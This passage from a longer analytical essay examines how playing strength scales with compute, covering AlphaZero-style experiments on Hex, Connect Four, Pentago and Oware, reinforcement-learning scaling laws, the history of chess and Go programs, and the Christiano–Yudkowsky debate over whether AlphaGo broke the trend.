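The size of the correction depends strongly on the constants. Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated them in 2024, and in their fit the benefit of extra data declines much faster. With their values, the same model's scaled total is about 1.3 × 10^23, less than a fifth of the raw total. Scaled FLOP is still better for comparing overtrained models with others, but it adds its own uncertainty. It also corrects only for the balance between model size and data, not for reinforcement learning or distillation.

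### Effective compute

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. The best-known estimate of that gain comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They collected results for about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard tests of text prediction. They then fitted a loss formula like the one above, but with N and D each multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the model's publication date. The sum of the two growth rates is the growth rate of effective compute. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold fall each year. The 90% interval runs from 2 to 22 months, or from a 64-fold to a 1.5-fold fall each year.

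Extending the central estimate back to 2014 implies that better methods had multiplied effective compute by about 22,000 by 2023, while actual compute had grown about a millionfold. But Ho and colleagues found no 22,000-fold gain in their data, and they warn that the benefit of a method can depend on scale, in which case no single multiplier can convert compute used with older methods into the equivalent amount with newer ones. For example, an older design called the LSTM can be more efficient than a transformer in small models and less efficient in large ones.

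An informal analysis from late 2025 produced much higher estimates. It used scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and tracked how the smallest training compute of any model that had reached each score fell over time. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average fall was about 60-fold a year and the median across score levels was 16-fold, with individual levels ranging from about twofold to about 30,000-fold. Ho and other collaborators had tried a similar calculation in 2025. They got a median of about tenfold, with a range from twofold to 400-fold, and considered the method unreliable.

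The 60-fold figure measures catch-up, meaning how much less compute later developers need to match an existing model. They can train on the output of earlier models, and they know that the goal is achievable. Catch-up also looks faster if the first model to reach a score used more compute than it needed. At one score level, xAI's Grok 3 came first, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Training methods did not improve tenfold in that week. Removing Grok 3 and another compute-heavy model, Llama 3.1 405B, lowers the average to 44-fold but leaves the median at about 16-fold.

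The catch-up figures may also overstate the improvement in training for other reasons. Newer models may owe part of their scores to tuning for the benchmarks. Many also reason at length before answering, which trades more compute per answer for less in training. But the 2024 estimate covers only pre-training, so it misses improvements in post-training. The evidence supports a rate above threefold a year for catching up, but it doesn't show that a developer at the frontier gains 60-fold a year from better methods.

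The slope of a graph of rating against effective compute depends heavily on how fast methods are assumed to improve. Suppose that ratings rise by 260 points a year and actual training compute grows fivefold. If methods improve threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold and the slope is about 220 points per tenfold increase. If methods improve 60-fold, effective compute grows 300-fold and the same ratings give a slope of only 105 points.

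### Models without a compute figure

Developers of the leading models used to publish enough information to make training compute easy to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-3, released in 2020, used 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. Pimpale and colleagues noted in 2025 that the figure is no longer public for most frontier models. Epoch AI made its own estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra.

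As of late 2025, the training compute estimates in the data behind the catch-up analysis varied in quality from model to model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had an estimate of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and Grok 3 had one graded Likely or better. The estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 4 were less certain, and OpenAI's o1 had no estimate good enough to use.

As of 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. If GPT-3 was on that trend in 2020, the largest recent runs would be around 3 × 10^27 FLOP. This estimate is a rough guide to the scale of training and can't be used to determine the compute of any individual model.

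Missing compute estimates can change which models appear to be on the frontier. If o1 used less compute than Grok 3, which is plausible, adding o1 to the graph would remove Grok 3 from the frontier at that score. A line through the plotted models therefore partly reflects which developers disclosed enough for an estimate.

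## Controlled experiments with board games

Hex is well suited to measuring the effect of compute because its rules work on a board of any size. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, the largest on which MoHex plays perfectly. His smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and his largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons each. He raised the compute limit for each training run from 10^12 FLOP on the smallest board to 10^17 on the largest. He saved snapshots of each network during training, spaced evenly in the logarithm of compute, which gave him 2,800 to rate.

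Rating the snapshots required about 700 million games, at 1,024 games per pair. Training and rating together took only about 600 hours on consumer graphics cards, because small networks are enough for small boards. One card could train an agent to perfect play on the 9×9 board in under three hours.

### One formula for seven boards

Jones fitted a single formula to the frontiers of all seven boards. For a board with n cells on each side, it has a floor at the level of random play,

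floor = 570 - 270 × n

and an incline that depends on training compute C,

incline = 510 × log10(C) - 430 × n - 4400.

The predicted rating follows the incline, but never falls below the floor or rises above zero, which is perfect play.

On every board, the rating rises by 510 points, which Jones rounds to 500, for each tenfold increase in compute. Adding one cell to each side lowers the rating by 430 points if compute stays the same. Making up that loss takes 430/510 of an order of magnitude more compute, or about seven times as much. The compute needed for perfect play therefore grows sevenfold with each step in board size, from about 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP on the 3×3 board to about 1.6 × 10^16 on the 9×9 board.

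In the formula, the incline from random to perfect play spans no more than half an order of magnitude of compute on the 3×3 board, but more than three and a half orders of magnitude on the 9×9 board. Most of the evidence that the line is straight therefore comes from the larger boards.

Two figures in Jones's discussion don't follow from his coefficients. He writes that with each step in board size, the compute needed to improve on random play grows fourfold and the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points. His coefficients give about twofold and 270 points. The 270-point figure fits better with his remark that random play on the 9×9 board is about 2,000 points below perfect play.

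Jones also tested whether results on small boards predict results on larger ones. He refitted the formula using only the boards up to a certain size, then compared its predictions with the frontiers on the boards he had left out. The error was small even with few boards and fell exponentially as he added more. The compute needed for a 9×9 agent can therefore be estimated well from experiments on smaller boards, which take much less compute. Ratings rose smoothly in these experiments. Jones had wondered whether they would jump at some level of compute or board size, which might mean that the networks had learned something important about the game. He cautions that the smoothness could be peculiar to Hex.

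Because cycles among the agents could have distorted the ratings, Jones repeated the analysis using only games against one top agent, with 64,000 games for each of the others. The frontiers were noisier but had the same shape. However, the slope rose from 510 to 600, and the compute needed for perfect play grew almost tenfold per step in board size instead of sevenfold. The weakest agents are hard to rate this way, because at a gap of 2,000 points the weaker player wins about one game in 100,000. Both methods produce a straight line, but its slope is uncertain by perhaps a fifth.

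### Exchanging training for play-time compute

All these ratings come from agents that searched 64 positions per move. Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions for snapshots trained on the 9×9 board. Each snapshot's rating followed an S-shaped curve, rising as the search grew and then levelling off.

Jones compared the combinations of training and search that produced the same rating and found that an agent trained with ten times as much compute can match the original agent's rating with about one-fifteenth of the compute during play, until the search is down to a single position. For example, if an agent trained with 10^15 FLOP uses 30 million FLOP per move, one trained with 10^16 FLOP could match it using 2 million per move. The extra training takes 9 × 10^15 FLOP and saves 28 million per move, so it reduces total compute after about 320 million moves.

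Using ten times more compute during play has about the same effect as using seven times more in training. If each tenfold increase in training compute adds 500 rating points, that equals roughly 425 points. A graph that mixes agents with very different amounts of play-time compute can therefore show large rating differences unrelated to training.

The rate at which training compute could be traded for play-time compute surprised Jones. He had expected that gaining strength would take much less compute during play than in training, because search during play has to improve only the move at hand, whereas training has to improve play across every position that might arise.

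Neumann and Gros gave fully trained Connect Four agents of different sizes the same play-time compute. A larger network takes more operations to evaluate a position, so the largest agents could search up to a hundred times fewer positions than the smallest. Ratings rose with network size at first, but the trend broke down for large networks. When all the agents had more compute per move, it held up to larger network sizes. So the best network for a player with little time to move may be smaller than the best one for a given training budget.

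### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros chose two games that differ in structure. A Connect Four player has at most seven moves to choose from. In Pentago, players place a marble on a 6×6 board and then rotate one of its four quadrants, trying to line up five marbles. A Pentago player can have 288 options in a turn. Pentago games average about 17 moves, compared with 25 for Connect Four. The Pentago pool had 714 agents, about half as many as the Connect Four pool.

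They first measured the effect of network size alone, training every agent for 10,000 updates, long enough that more training would have helped little. Playing strength grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.88 in Connect Four and 0.87 in Pentago, or about 350 Elo points for each tenfold increase in size. After shorter training, Elo plotted against the logarithm of network size still followed a straight line, but a less steep one.

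The compute exponent in Pentago was 0.55, the same as in Connect Four. Because of this match, Neumann and Gros suggested that games might fall into classes with shared exponents.

Ratings in Pentago also stopped rising near perfect play. To check this, Neumann and Gros built a benchmark player from their best agent, gave it ten times as much search, and had it play the early part of each game perfectly using a four-terabyte database of solved positions. The largest agents' ratings levelled off just below this player's.

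The two exponents together predict how large a network should be for a given training budget. Along the frontier, strength grows as C^0.55. Networks with enough training have strength proportional to N^0.88, where N is the number of parameters. If both hold for the best network size, then

N^0.88 ∝ C^0.55, so N ∝ C^(0.55/0.88) ≈ C^0.62.

With ten times more compute, the optimal network is therefore about four times larger, and the rest of the increase goes into longer training. The networks on the actual frontier grew at almost exactly this rate in both games. This agreement is a useful check because Neumann and Gros fitted only the constant in the last formula and took the exponent from the other two measurements.

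Ratings also showed a trend that did not appear in an ordinary test of the networks. Neumann and Gros had their Connect Four networks evaluate positions from random games and compared the results with those of a perfect solver. The error in predicting the winner barely changed with network size, and rose for larger networks. The error in choosing moves fell as the networks grew, but the smallest networks did worse than they would have by giving every legal move the same probability. In language models, by contrast, the loss on test data follows the scaling law.

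### Were AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero too small?

Neumann and Gros extended their formula for the best network size to the compute that DeepMind used for AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Both networks are far smaller than the formula recommends. If the formula applies, DeepMind could have built stronger programs with the same compute by training networks up to a hundred times larger for a shorter time.

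The published training curves give this some support. Both programs improved very little late in training, whereas the Connect Four agents reached the frontier while still improving.

But Neumann and Gros are cautious about applying the formula to Go, chess and shogi. Those games have larger boards, more possible moves and different ways of winning. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero used residual convolutional networks, whereas the Connect Four and Pentago agents used simple fully connected ones. A small network also runs faster during play, which helps when there is a time limit.

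The extrapolation is also sensitive to the exponent. In Oware, a third game that Neumann and Gros tried, the best network size grew as compute to the power 0.49 instead of 0.62. Over a millionfold increase in compute, the sizes predicted by these exponents differ by a factor of six. The Oware formula still puts both DeepMind networks below the best size, but by much less.

### Games in which bigger networks play worse

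In Oware, a game in which players move seeds around twelve pits and capture them, ratings rose with network size at first, but the largest networks were clearly weaker than the medium-sized ones. A larger network can represent any strategy that a smaller one can, so something must have gone wrong in training. In 2022, Neumann and Gros suspected that the cause was how their software encoded the board for the network, using whole numbers where the other games used zeros and ones.

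Two years later, Neumann and Gros (2024) offered a different explanation in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*. They found the same reversal in checkers and traced it to how often different positions occur. Under Zipf's law, which describes word frequencies in ordinary text, the nth most common item appears about 1/n times as often as the most common one. Board positions in Connect Four and Pentago follow a similar law, with an exponent between about 0.8 and 1.

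The law arises because games branch. If every position allows seven moves, there are seven times as many positions after each move, and each is on average a seventh as common. The most common positions are therefore normally openings. Neumann and Gros found the same law in games with random moves, so it doesn't depend on strategy.

According to one theory of language models, networks learn frequent tasks first, and larger networks learn more of the less frequent ones. Connect Four agents behaved roughly this way. They predicted the results of common positions more accurately than those of rare ones, and larger networks were more accurate overall. Neumann and Gros tested this on positions from the agents' own games, whereas their earlier test used random positions. The agents' greater accuracy on common positions is surprising because these positions come early in the game and take a solver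 the longest to work out.

In Oware and checkers, captured pieces leave the board, so many different games end in the same few nearly empty positions. These positions become as common as some openings. More than 80% of the Oware positions ranked below about the 160 most common come from late in the game.

The larger Oware networks predicted these endings better than the smaller networks, but they predicted openings worse. During training, the largest network's predictions for openings improved and then got worse, while its predictions for endings kept improving. Endings matter less for playing strength because so few moves are left that even a poor network can find the best one by search.

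Neumann and Gros suggest that the difference comes from how much the correct answers change during training. As agents improve, the likely result of an opening changes, so the network has to keep relearning it. But a nearly finished game has much the same result whoever is playing. A large network can learn many endings, and it may retain them while losing some of what it knew about openings.

The evidence for this mechanism is incomplete. Leaving late positions out of training did not fix the problem in Oware, and the link with position frequencies is harder to see in checkers. Neumann and Gros say there is still no full theory connecting position frequencies to Elo ratings. They also point out that games of Go and chess don't usually converge on a small set of endings, so the reversal need not occur there.

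A graph of the frontier would not reveal this failure. In Oware, the frontier of rating against compute was straight over several orders of magnitude, because the failed large networks never reached it.

### Why is the Hex line steeper?

The controlled experiments give the following slopes.

| Game | Source | Training method | Elo points per tenfold compute | Compute exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
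| Hex | Jones | AlphaZero | 500 | 1.25 |
| Connect Four | Neumann and Gros | AlphaZero | 220 | 0.55 |
| Pentago | Neumann and Gros | AlphaZero | 220 | 0.55 |
| Oware | Neumann and Gros | AlphaZero | 148 | 0.37 |
| Starpilot | Zheng and colleagues | A2C | 241 | 0.60 |
| Craftax | Zheng and colleagues | A2C | 224 | 0.56 |

Fogelson and colleagues treat the results for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago as examples of the same kind of power law, but the exponents differ greatly. A tenfold advantage in compute gives winning odds of about 18 to one in Hex and 3.5 to one in Connect Four.

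Neumann and Gros say the reason is unclear but could be the difference between the games or the shape of the networks, since Jones varied both width and depth while they varied only width. The Oware result suggests that the game matters, because they used the same training method as for Connect Four. However, the large Oware networks failed, which made the Oware slope harder to measure.

Tuning may also be part of the reason. Neumann and Gros kept nearly all of their software's default settings, and they warn that better settings could change their exponents, as happened with the early scaling laws for language models. Jones adapted AlphaZero much more to his small boards. He trained on batches of about 32,000 positions, compared with 1,024 for Neumann and Gros, and searched 64 positions per move, compared with their 300. He also set the search to explore unlikely moves much less.

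The slope can also depend on the games used for rating. Connect Four and Pentago games can end in draws, which compress rating gaps, but Hex games can't. Neumann and Gros also had their agents choose moves with some randomness, controlled by a temperature setting, because otherwise two agents would play the same game every time. In the 2024 paper, changing this temperature without retraining the agents changed the slope of rating against network size. This happened even at low temperatures, where the change didn't affect how likely the agents were to choose a perfect move.

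*Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends comparing Elo ratings from different papers only when the tournaments are identical. The choice of opponents can also affect slopes, and it partly caused the change from 510 to 600 in Jones's own data. It is unlikely to explain a slope more than twice as steep. The obvious way to find the cause would be to train both versions of AlphaZero on the same game, but none of these papers does so.

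### Video games and chess without search

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes OpenAI Five, which learned the game by playing against itself and eventually beat the world champions. A graph plots the system's rating over the course of training, using a rating method similar to Elo called TrueSkill, and marks the points where it began to beat stronger opponents. The graph follows only one system, like a single S-shaped curve in Jones's data, so it doesn't show how much a larger training run would raise the rating.

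Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, trained networks of many sizes on a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Along the frontier, TrueSkill rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, but fell below the line at high ratings. They suspect that their family of networks had a maximum rating, though they had too little data near the top to estimate it. A line can therefore flatten because of the method used, even when better play is still possible.

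Hilton and colleagues also studied single-player games, where the usual measure is the average score. Scores don't always rise evenly with skill. In Starpilot, a shooting game, an agent needs some ability to aim and dodge to reach 5 or 10 points, but not much more to reach 15 or 20. To avoid this problem, they measured each agent by the least compute any network in the family would need to match its score, which they call "intrinsic performance".

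On a graph of intrinsic performance against compute, the frontier is a straight line by definition. The measure is useful for finding the best network size, but it can't predict how well an agent will play with more compute than anyone has tried.

CoinRun, one of their games, needs no such correction, because an agent either collects a coin or fails, and its success rate can be converted into odds. The odds of success grew as compute to the power 0.40 on the easy setting and 0.48 on the hard one. If we treat the game level as an opponent of fixed strength, these exponents correspond to slopes of 160 and 192 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. These slopes are close to those in the table, although the agents never played each other.

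The results for network size were less consistent. The best size grew as compute raised to a power of about 0.40 to 0.65 in CoinRun, Starpilot and a third game, FruitBot, and about 0.76 in Dota 2. Hilton and colleagues advise against relying on the exact values. One reason is that they took snapshots from long training runs. The best result at a smaller budget may require a separate run with its own schedule for the learning rate, which controls the size of each update.

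Zheng and colleagues used separate runs for each compute budget. They also fitted formulas for the learning rate and the amount of data in each update to choose suitable settings for larger runs. The best network size, measured by the operations needed per video frame, grew as compute to the power 0.44 in Starpilot and 0.43 in Craftax, a survival game with dungeons. At ten times the compute used for the fit, the predicted size was 31% too large in Starpilot and 3% too large in Craftax. Even so, Starpilot agents of the predicted size were only about 8 Elo points weaker than the best ones.

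They then tested whether Elo or the average score gave better forecasts. A straight line through the Starpilot scores fitted the smaller runs well but predicted the larger ones poorly, and in Craftax it didn't fit even the smaller runs. The Elo lines did much better in both games. This is good evidence that the choice of measure affects how predictable progress looks, although Elo ratings don't measure how much of the game an agent can complete. On the benchmark's own scale, the largest Craftax run scored 54.0% after 135 billion frames of play, compared with a previous best of 20.6% after 4 billion.

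Craftax also had a reversal at small scale, where a larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 FLOP, lost to it at 3 × 10^14 and beat it again at 10^15. Around the middle budget, agents stopped fighting on the first level as they learned to enter the dungeon, which brings more reward. Zheng and colleagues think that replacing one skill with another needed little extra network capacity, so the smaller network benefited from seeing more frames for the same compute. The overall trend continued upwards, but someone who had tested only those two sizes up to the middle budget would have concluded that larger networks were worse.

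There is less evidence from chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) compares transformers that choose moves without searching ahead. They have 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters and were trained on 10 million games. The larger networks played better in a tournament among the programs and in games on the website Lichess, and they solved more chess puzzles. The largest reached a grandmaster-level blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess.

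This supports the idea that bigger networks play better even without search, but three sizes are too few to establish a straight-line trend, and the comparison uses parameter count rather than training compute. Small training sets also limited the largest networks, which overfitted, learning details of the training positions that did not help with new ones. A network that learns from a fixed collection of games eventually runs out of new positions, whereas AlphaZero can generate more games as its training budget grows.

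## Chess and Go programs over the decades

The ratings of chess and Go programs rose over the decades as computers got faster, programmers found better methods and a few teams spent far more than the rest. These changes often happened in the same years, so it takes further work to tell how much each contributed.

A traditional chess engine uses little or no training compute. Programmers write the rules by which it evaluates a position, and before each move it searches thousands or millions of positions. A faster computer lets it search more of them in the same time. Historical graphs of chess ratings against compute therefore usually show the compute used during play, and their slopes measure how ratings change with that compute rather than with training compute, as in training experiments.

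### The Swedish rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association plays programs against one another on standard computers at tournament speed and calculates ratings from thousands of games. Its series of yearly leaders begins in 1984 with the Novag Super Constellation, which had a 4 MHz processor and a rating of 1,631. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) compares this series with the ratings of human champions. Engines on ordinary PCs reached Garry Kasparov's level, about 2,850, around 2006, an average gain of about 55 points a year since 1984.

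The rate since then looks similar. *Measuring hardware overhang* (Hippke, 2020) puts the engine Stockfish 8 at about 3,400 and the later Stockfish 11 about 150 points higher, which implies roughly 50 points a year from 2006 to 2020. These ratings may not be on quite the same scale as the Swedish ones. Progress before 1984 was probably slower. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by the research project AI Impacts, puts a human beginner at about 800 and estimates that programs took about 49 years to get from there to superhuman play. If they were at 800 in 1957, they gained about 30 points a year up to 1984.

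AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* finds a roughly straight line in the Swedish ratings from 1984 to 2018, with no jump as large as ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The largest jump, in 2008, equaled about four years of progress. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates the same jump to 2007 and puts it at a little over five years, so its size depends on how one draws the earlier trend.

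At the time of that jump, the Swedish testers began using a faster computer with more memory, and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Two other rating lists, whose testers kept their old hardware, also jumped, but by roughly 120 points less. The new computer seems to account for about 120 points and Rybka for the rest, although Hippke says that similar lists show no such jump. Either way, the yearly gains combine hardware and software improvements, because the "standard" hardware gets faster whenever the testers replace it.

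### Modern engines on slow computers

Hippke separated the effects of better hardware and better software by running one program at many speeds. He had Stockfish 8, which doesn't use a neural network, play 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and a series of older engines. To imitate older computers, he limited the number of positions the engine could search, then used published benchmarks to work out which processors could have searched that many.

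Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486 PC from 1994. Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, was an IBM supercomputer with 480 special chess chips. Hippke calls this gap a hardware overhang, meaning that fast enough computers already exist but nobody has written software that makes full use of them. He estimated the overhang in chess at about ten years, or two to three orders of magnitude in compute.

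When Hippke repeated the experiment in 2021, he matched the engine's search speed to old PCs directly instead of using a general measure of processor speed. His estimate of when Stockfish 8 could have reached Kasparov's level on a PC moved from 1994 to 1997. Since real PC engines reached that level in about 2006, the overhang was still about ten years. He warns that the match between search speed and year could be off by a factor of a few for the older machines.

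In this second experiment, he halved the engine's compute twelve times. Grouping the steps in fours shows how the value of extra compute changed.

| Positions searched per move | Rating | Elo points per doubling | Elo points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 68,000 | 1,903 to 2,802 | 225 | 747 |
| 68,000 to 1.1 million | 2,802 to 3,205 | 101 | 335 |
| 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3,205 to 3,302 | 24 | 81 |

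A common rule of thumb in computer chess is 70 points per doubling, but the gain varies along this curve. The individual steps are noisy: the 14-point gap at the top comes from only 100 games and could easily be off by another 14 points. Frequent draws between strong engines also shrink the gaps. Even so, a ninefold fall in the gain per doubling is too large to be noise. The curve also bends at different places for different programs. Gains fell below 70 points per doubling at about four million positions per move for Houdini 3, an engine from 2013, and at about one million for Stockfish 8.

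The curve bends because the program stays the same and only the amount of search grows. Jones's Hex agents behaved similarly when he varied how much they searched. In a training experiment, the frontier can stay straight because different networks form it at different levels of compute.

Neural networks make comparisons with old hardware harder. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that works like AlphaZero, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach an Elo rating of 3,000 on a 1990s PC. Some networks might not run on a PC that old.

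### Old engines on fast computers

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, wanted to know how much of the progress in chess had come from software, so Hippke ran Fritz, which won the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, alongside Stockfish 8 at a range of speeds. Christiano estimated that a team with Stockfish 8 could have won in 1995 with about one-fiftieth of the winner's compute. That is an improvement of a little over 20% a year over two decades. Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the training compute needed for language models by a factor of three each year.

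Hardware made a bigger difference than software to the cost of winning in 1995. With modern computers, a team could have bought the winner's compute for far less than a thousandth of the price. But software is the main cause of progress to the 2015 level of play, because Fritz gains so little from extra speed at the top of its range that faster hardware would hardly help it reach that level.

A formula from the same online discussion shows how both answers can be right. Suppose that

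rating = log(log(C)) + t

where C is compute, t is time and constants don't matter. If compute grows exponentially, we can choose units in which log(C) equals t. The rating is then log(t) + t, and it rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The 1/t comes from hardware and shrinks over time, while the 1 comes from software and stays constant. In such a world hardware dominates early progress and software dominates later progress, so the share due to each depends on the period. The formula is only a guess at the shape of the curve.

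Software progress used some compute too. Engine developers test each change to the code by playing thousands of fast games, and the number of positions per move doesn't include that compute. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly to limit this problem, because Stockfish 12 and later versions use a neural network that requires training.

### Belle and the flattening curve

The question of whether ratings flatten goes back to the late 1970s, when Ken Thompson tested Belle, the chess machine he had built at Bell Labs, by playing copies of it against each other at different search depths. Chess programmers measure depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one side. Searching one ply deeper meant examining about 5.5 times as many positions.

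In the first test, each copy of Belle played 20 games against a copy that searched one ply deeper. The three-ply version scored 4 points out of 20 against the four-ply version, which corresponds to a gap of 241 Elo points. The four-ply version scored 5.5 against the five-ply version, a gap of 168. A larger test then matched every pair of depths from four to nine plies, with 20 games per pair.

At the time, people in the field expected about 100 points for each doubling of speed. A factor of 5.5 is nearly two and a half doublings, so each ply should add about 250 points. Thompson found that this held for weaker versions, but that gains shrank above a rating of about 2000. In a 2005 interview, he called the curve "asymptotic", but said the machines of the early 1980s were still on its steep part, so nobody could tell where it would level off.

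A commenter on Hippke's post doubts that Belle's gains were levelling off. He suspects that Thompson, who was short of compute, mistook a logarithmic law or a power law for a plateau, and that Belle might have kept improving as Jones's Hex agents did. But Thompson measured gains per ply, and each ply multiplies compute by about the same factor, so under a logarithmic law every ply would add about the same number of points.

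The small number of games is a better reason for doubt, because the standard error of a gap measured over 20 games is about 90 points at these scores, so the fall from 241 to 168 could be chance. The larger test is stronger evidence because it compared each depth with several others. Stockfish 8 also gains less with each doubling, though mostly at ratings far above 2000. Jones's straight line is not evidence against this, since his agents became stronger through more training rather than deeper search.

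### Six decades in one regression

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Neil Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) is the broadest statistical study of this history. It collects data on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and on Go programs since 1990, and fits a straight line to ratings against the logarithm of computing speed.

| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of compute | Positions per second | Floating-point operations per second |
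| Data points in the fit | 31 | 104 |
| Elo points per tenfold compute | 242 | 246 |
| Standard error of the slope | 16 | 24 |
| Variation in ratings that the line accounts for | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 points | 396 points |
| Growth in compute per year | 38% | 95% |

The chess slope of 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute is close to the 200 that the Deep Blue team assumed when planning its hardware. Chess ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year. Compute grew by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which corresponds to 34 points, or about 90% of the gain. This doesn't necessarily mean that software hardly mattered.

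The regression can't show that compute caused 88% of the improvement, because its estimate for compute also includes the effect of software improvements made in the same decades. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the contribution of compute includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They argue that compute does improve performance, since engineers have tested this directly and owners kept paying for larger machines. Their argument is convincing, and Hippke's experiments support it, but it doesn't establish the 88% figure.

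The regression can obscure large differences between individual programs. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions per second, and Hippke gives it a rating of about 2,900. Stockfish 8 has a rating of 3,302 on a PC that searches 777,000 positions per second. The ratings come from different pools, but that is unlikely to explain why Stockfish is rated about 400 points higher while searching about 250 times fewer positions per second.

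These slopes of 242 and 246 are also close to the 220 for Connect Four and the 241 for Starpilot, but the agreement means little because those experiments measured the effect of training compute and these slopes don't. For the same reason, the chess line is not a basis for predicting the slope when language models are plotted against training compute.

### AlphaGo and the programs before it

Go programs remained weak for decades, and their early ratings are unreliable because the programs seldom played in human tournaments. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* reports this warning from David Fotland, who wrote one of the leading early programs. In 2006, programmers began to use Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by simulating many continuations, and programs improved considerably. By 2012, the best had reached about amateur 4 or 5 dan.

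DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. Shortly before the second match, Brundage asked in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* how much of the advance came from hardware. DeepMind had tested AlphaGo on machines of different sizes, with two seconds per move.

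AlphaGo had a rating of around 2200 on 48 processors and one graphics chip, only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading programs before it. Moving it to 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips was enough to raise its rating to well over 3000, from amateur to professional strength. Brundage extended the trend from two seconds per move to about five minutes and found that the extra time might be enough to reach Lee Sedol's level, around 3500, if the returns stayed the same.

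He concluded that the improvement over earlier programs on equal hardware was probably real but much smaller than the headline results suggested. DeepMind also found that AlphaGo's networks outperformed every earlier program even without tree search, which points to better methods. The hardware comparison leaves out training. The small version of AlphaGo could use fully trained networks, so it was small only during play.

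AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. According to MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, it learned without any human games, became superhuman after three days and was the strongest version yet. It ran on four of Google's AI chips (TPUs), while the version that beat Lee Sedol had used 48. Thompson and colleagues give AlphaGo Zero a rating of more than 5,100. On their line for Go, with compute measured in gigaflops, that rating would require about 4 × 10^23 operations per second, far more than four TPUs can perform. AlphaGo Zero needed relatively little compute during play because DeepMind had used so much to train it, and its training compute is also an outlier.

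### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Christiano debated this question in 2021 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as part of a larger disagreement about whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, lists chess engines among Christiano's examples of gradual progress and AlphaGo among Yudkowsky's examples of sudden jumps.

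Christiano began with the traditional measure of strength in Go, the number of handicap stones needed to make a game even. Programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980. The AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was close to the trend. Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the same kind of trend in 2011 and predicted superhuman Go in four years, only one year too early.

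The later versions are harder to fit in. Christiano put the strongest about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012 and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year. That gives

3,200/200 = 16 years of progress

in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. He took off at least two years for faster hardware during play, and a little more because self-play tends to exaggerate rating gaps between strong programs. His final estimate was that DeepMind had come out about ten years ahead, up from five or six when the discussion began. Measured by date, then, even the advocate of gradual progress accepted a large jump.

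Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in handicap stones, because anyone looking back can try different measures until one gives a smooth line. He asked what the chess graph would look like in pawn handicaps. He also thought that going from strong amateur to top professional in four years was an enormous leap, and wondered whether the amateur ratings held only under special conditions such as fast games. Christiano replied that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

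CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) points out that taking logarithms turns any exponential trend into a straight one, so people can choose whichever they prefer. The objection that the scale was chosen in hindsight is easier to answer for chess, because chess officials adopted Elo long before anyone argued about AI progress, and the US Chess Federation spaces its classes of players evenly, 200 points apart. Go has no equally settled scale. Thompson and colleagues convert ranks to ratings differently from Christiano and get an average gain of 84 points a year, compared with his 200. These figures are on different scales, so it would be meaningless to divide his 3,200-point jump by their 84 and call the result 38 years of progress.

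The trend a graph shows depends as much on which systems it includes as on its scale. A Go graph that stops at the Fan Hui match shows AlphaGo near the trend, but one that continues to AlphaGo Zero shows a jump about a decade ahead of it. Chess progress looks smooth in the Swedish series, which leaves out Deep Blue. PCs took about nine years to catch up with Deep Blue, so adding it would produce a jump in 1997 nearly as large as the one Christiano accepted for Go.

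Plotting Go ratings against the compute used during play removes much of the first AlphaGo's lead, but AlphaGo Zero is still far above the trend line. Plotting them against training compute shows hardly any earlier trend for comparison, because most earlier Go programs involved little training.

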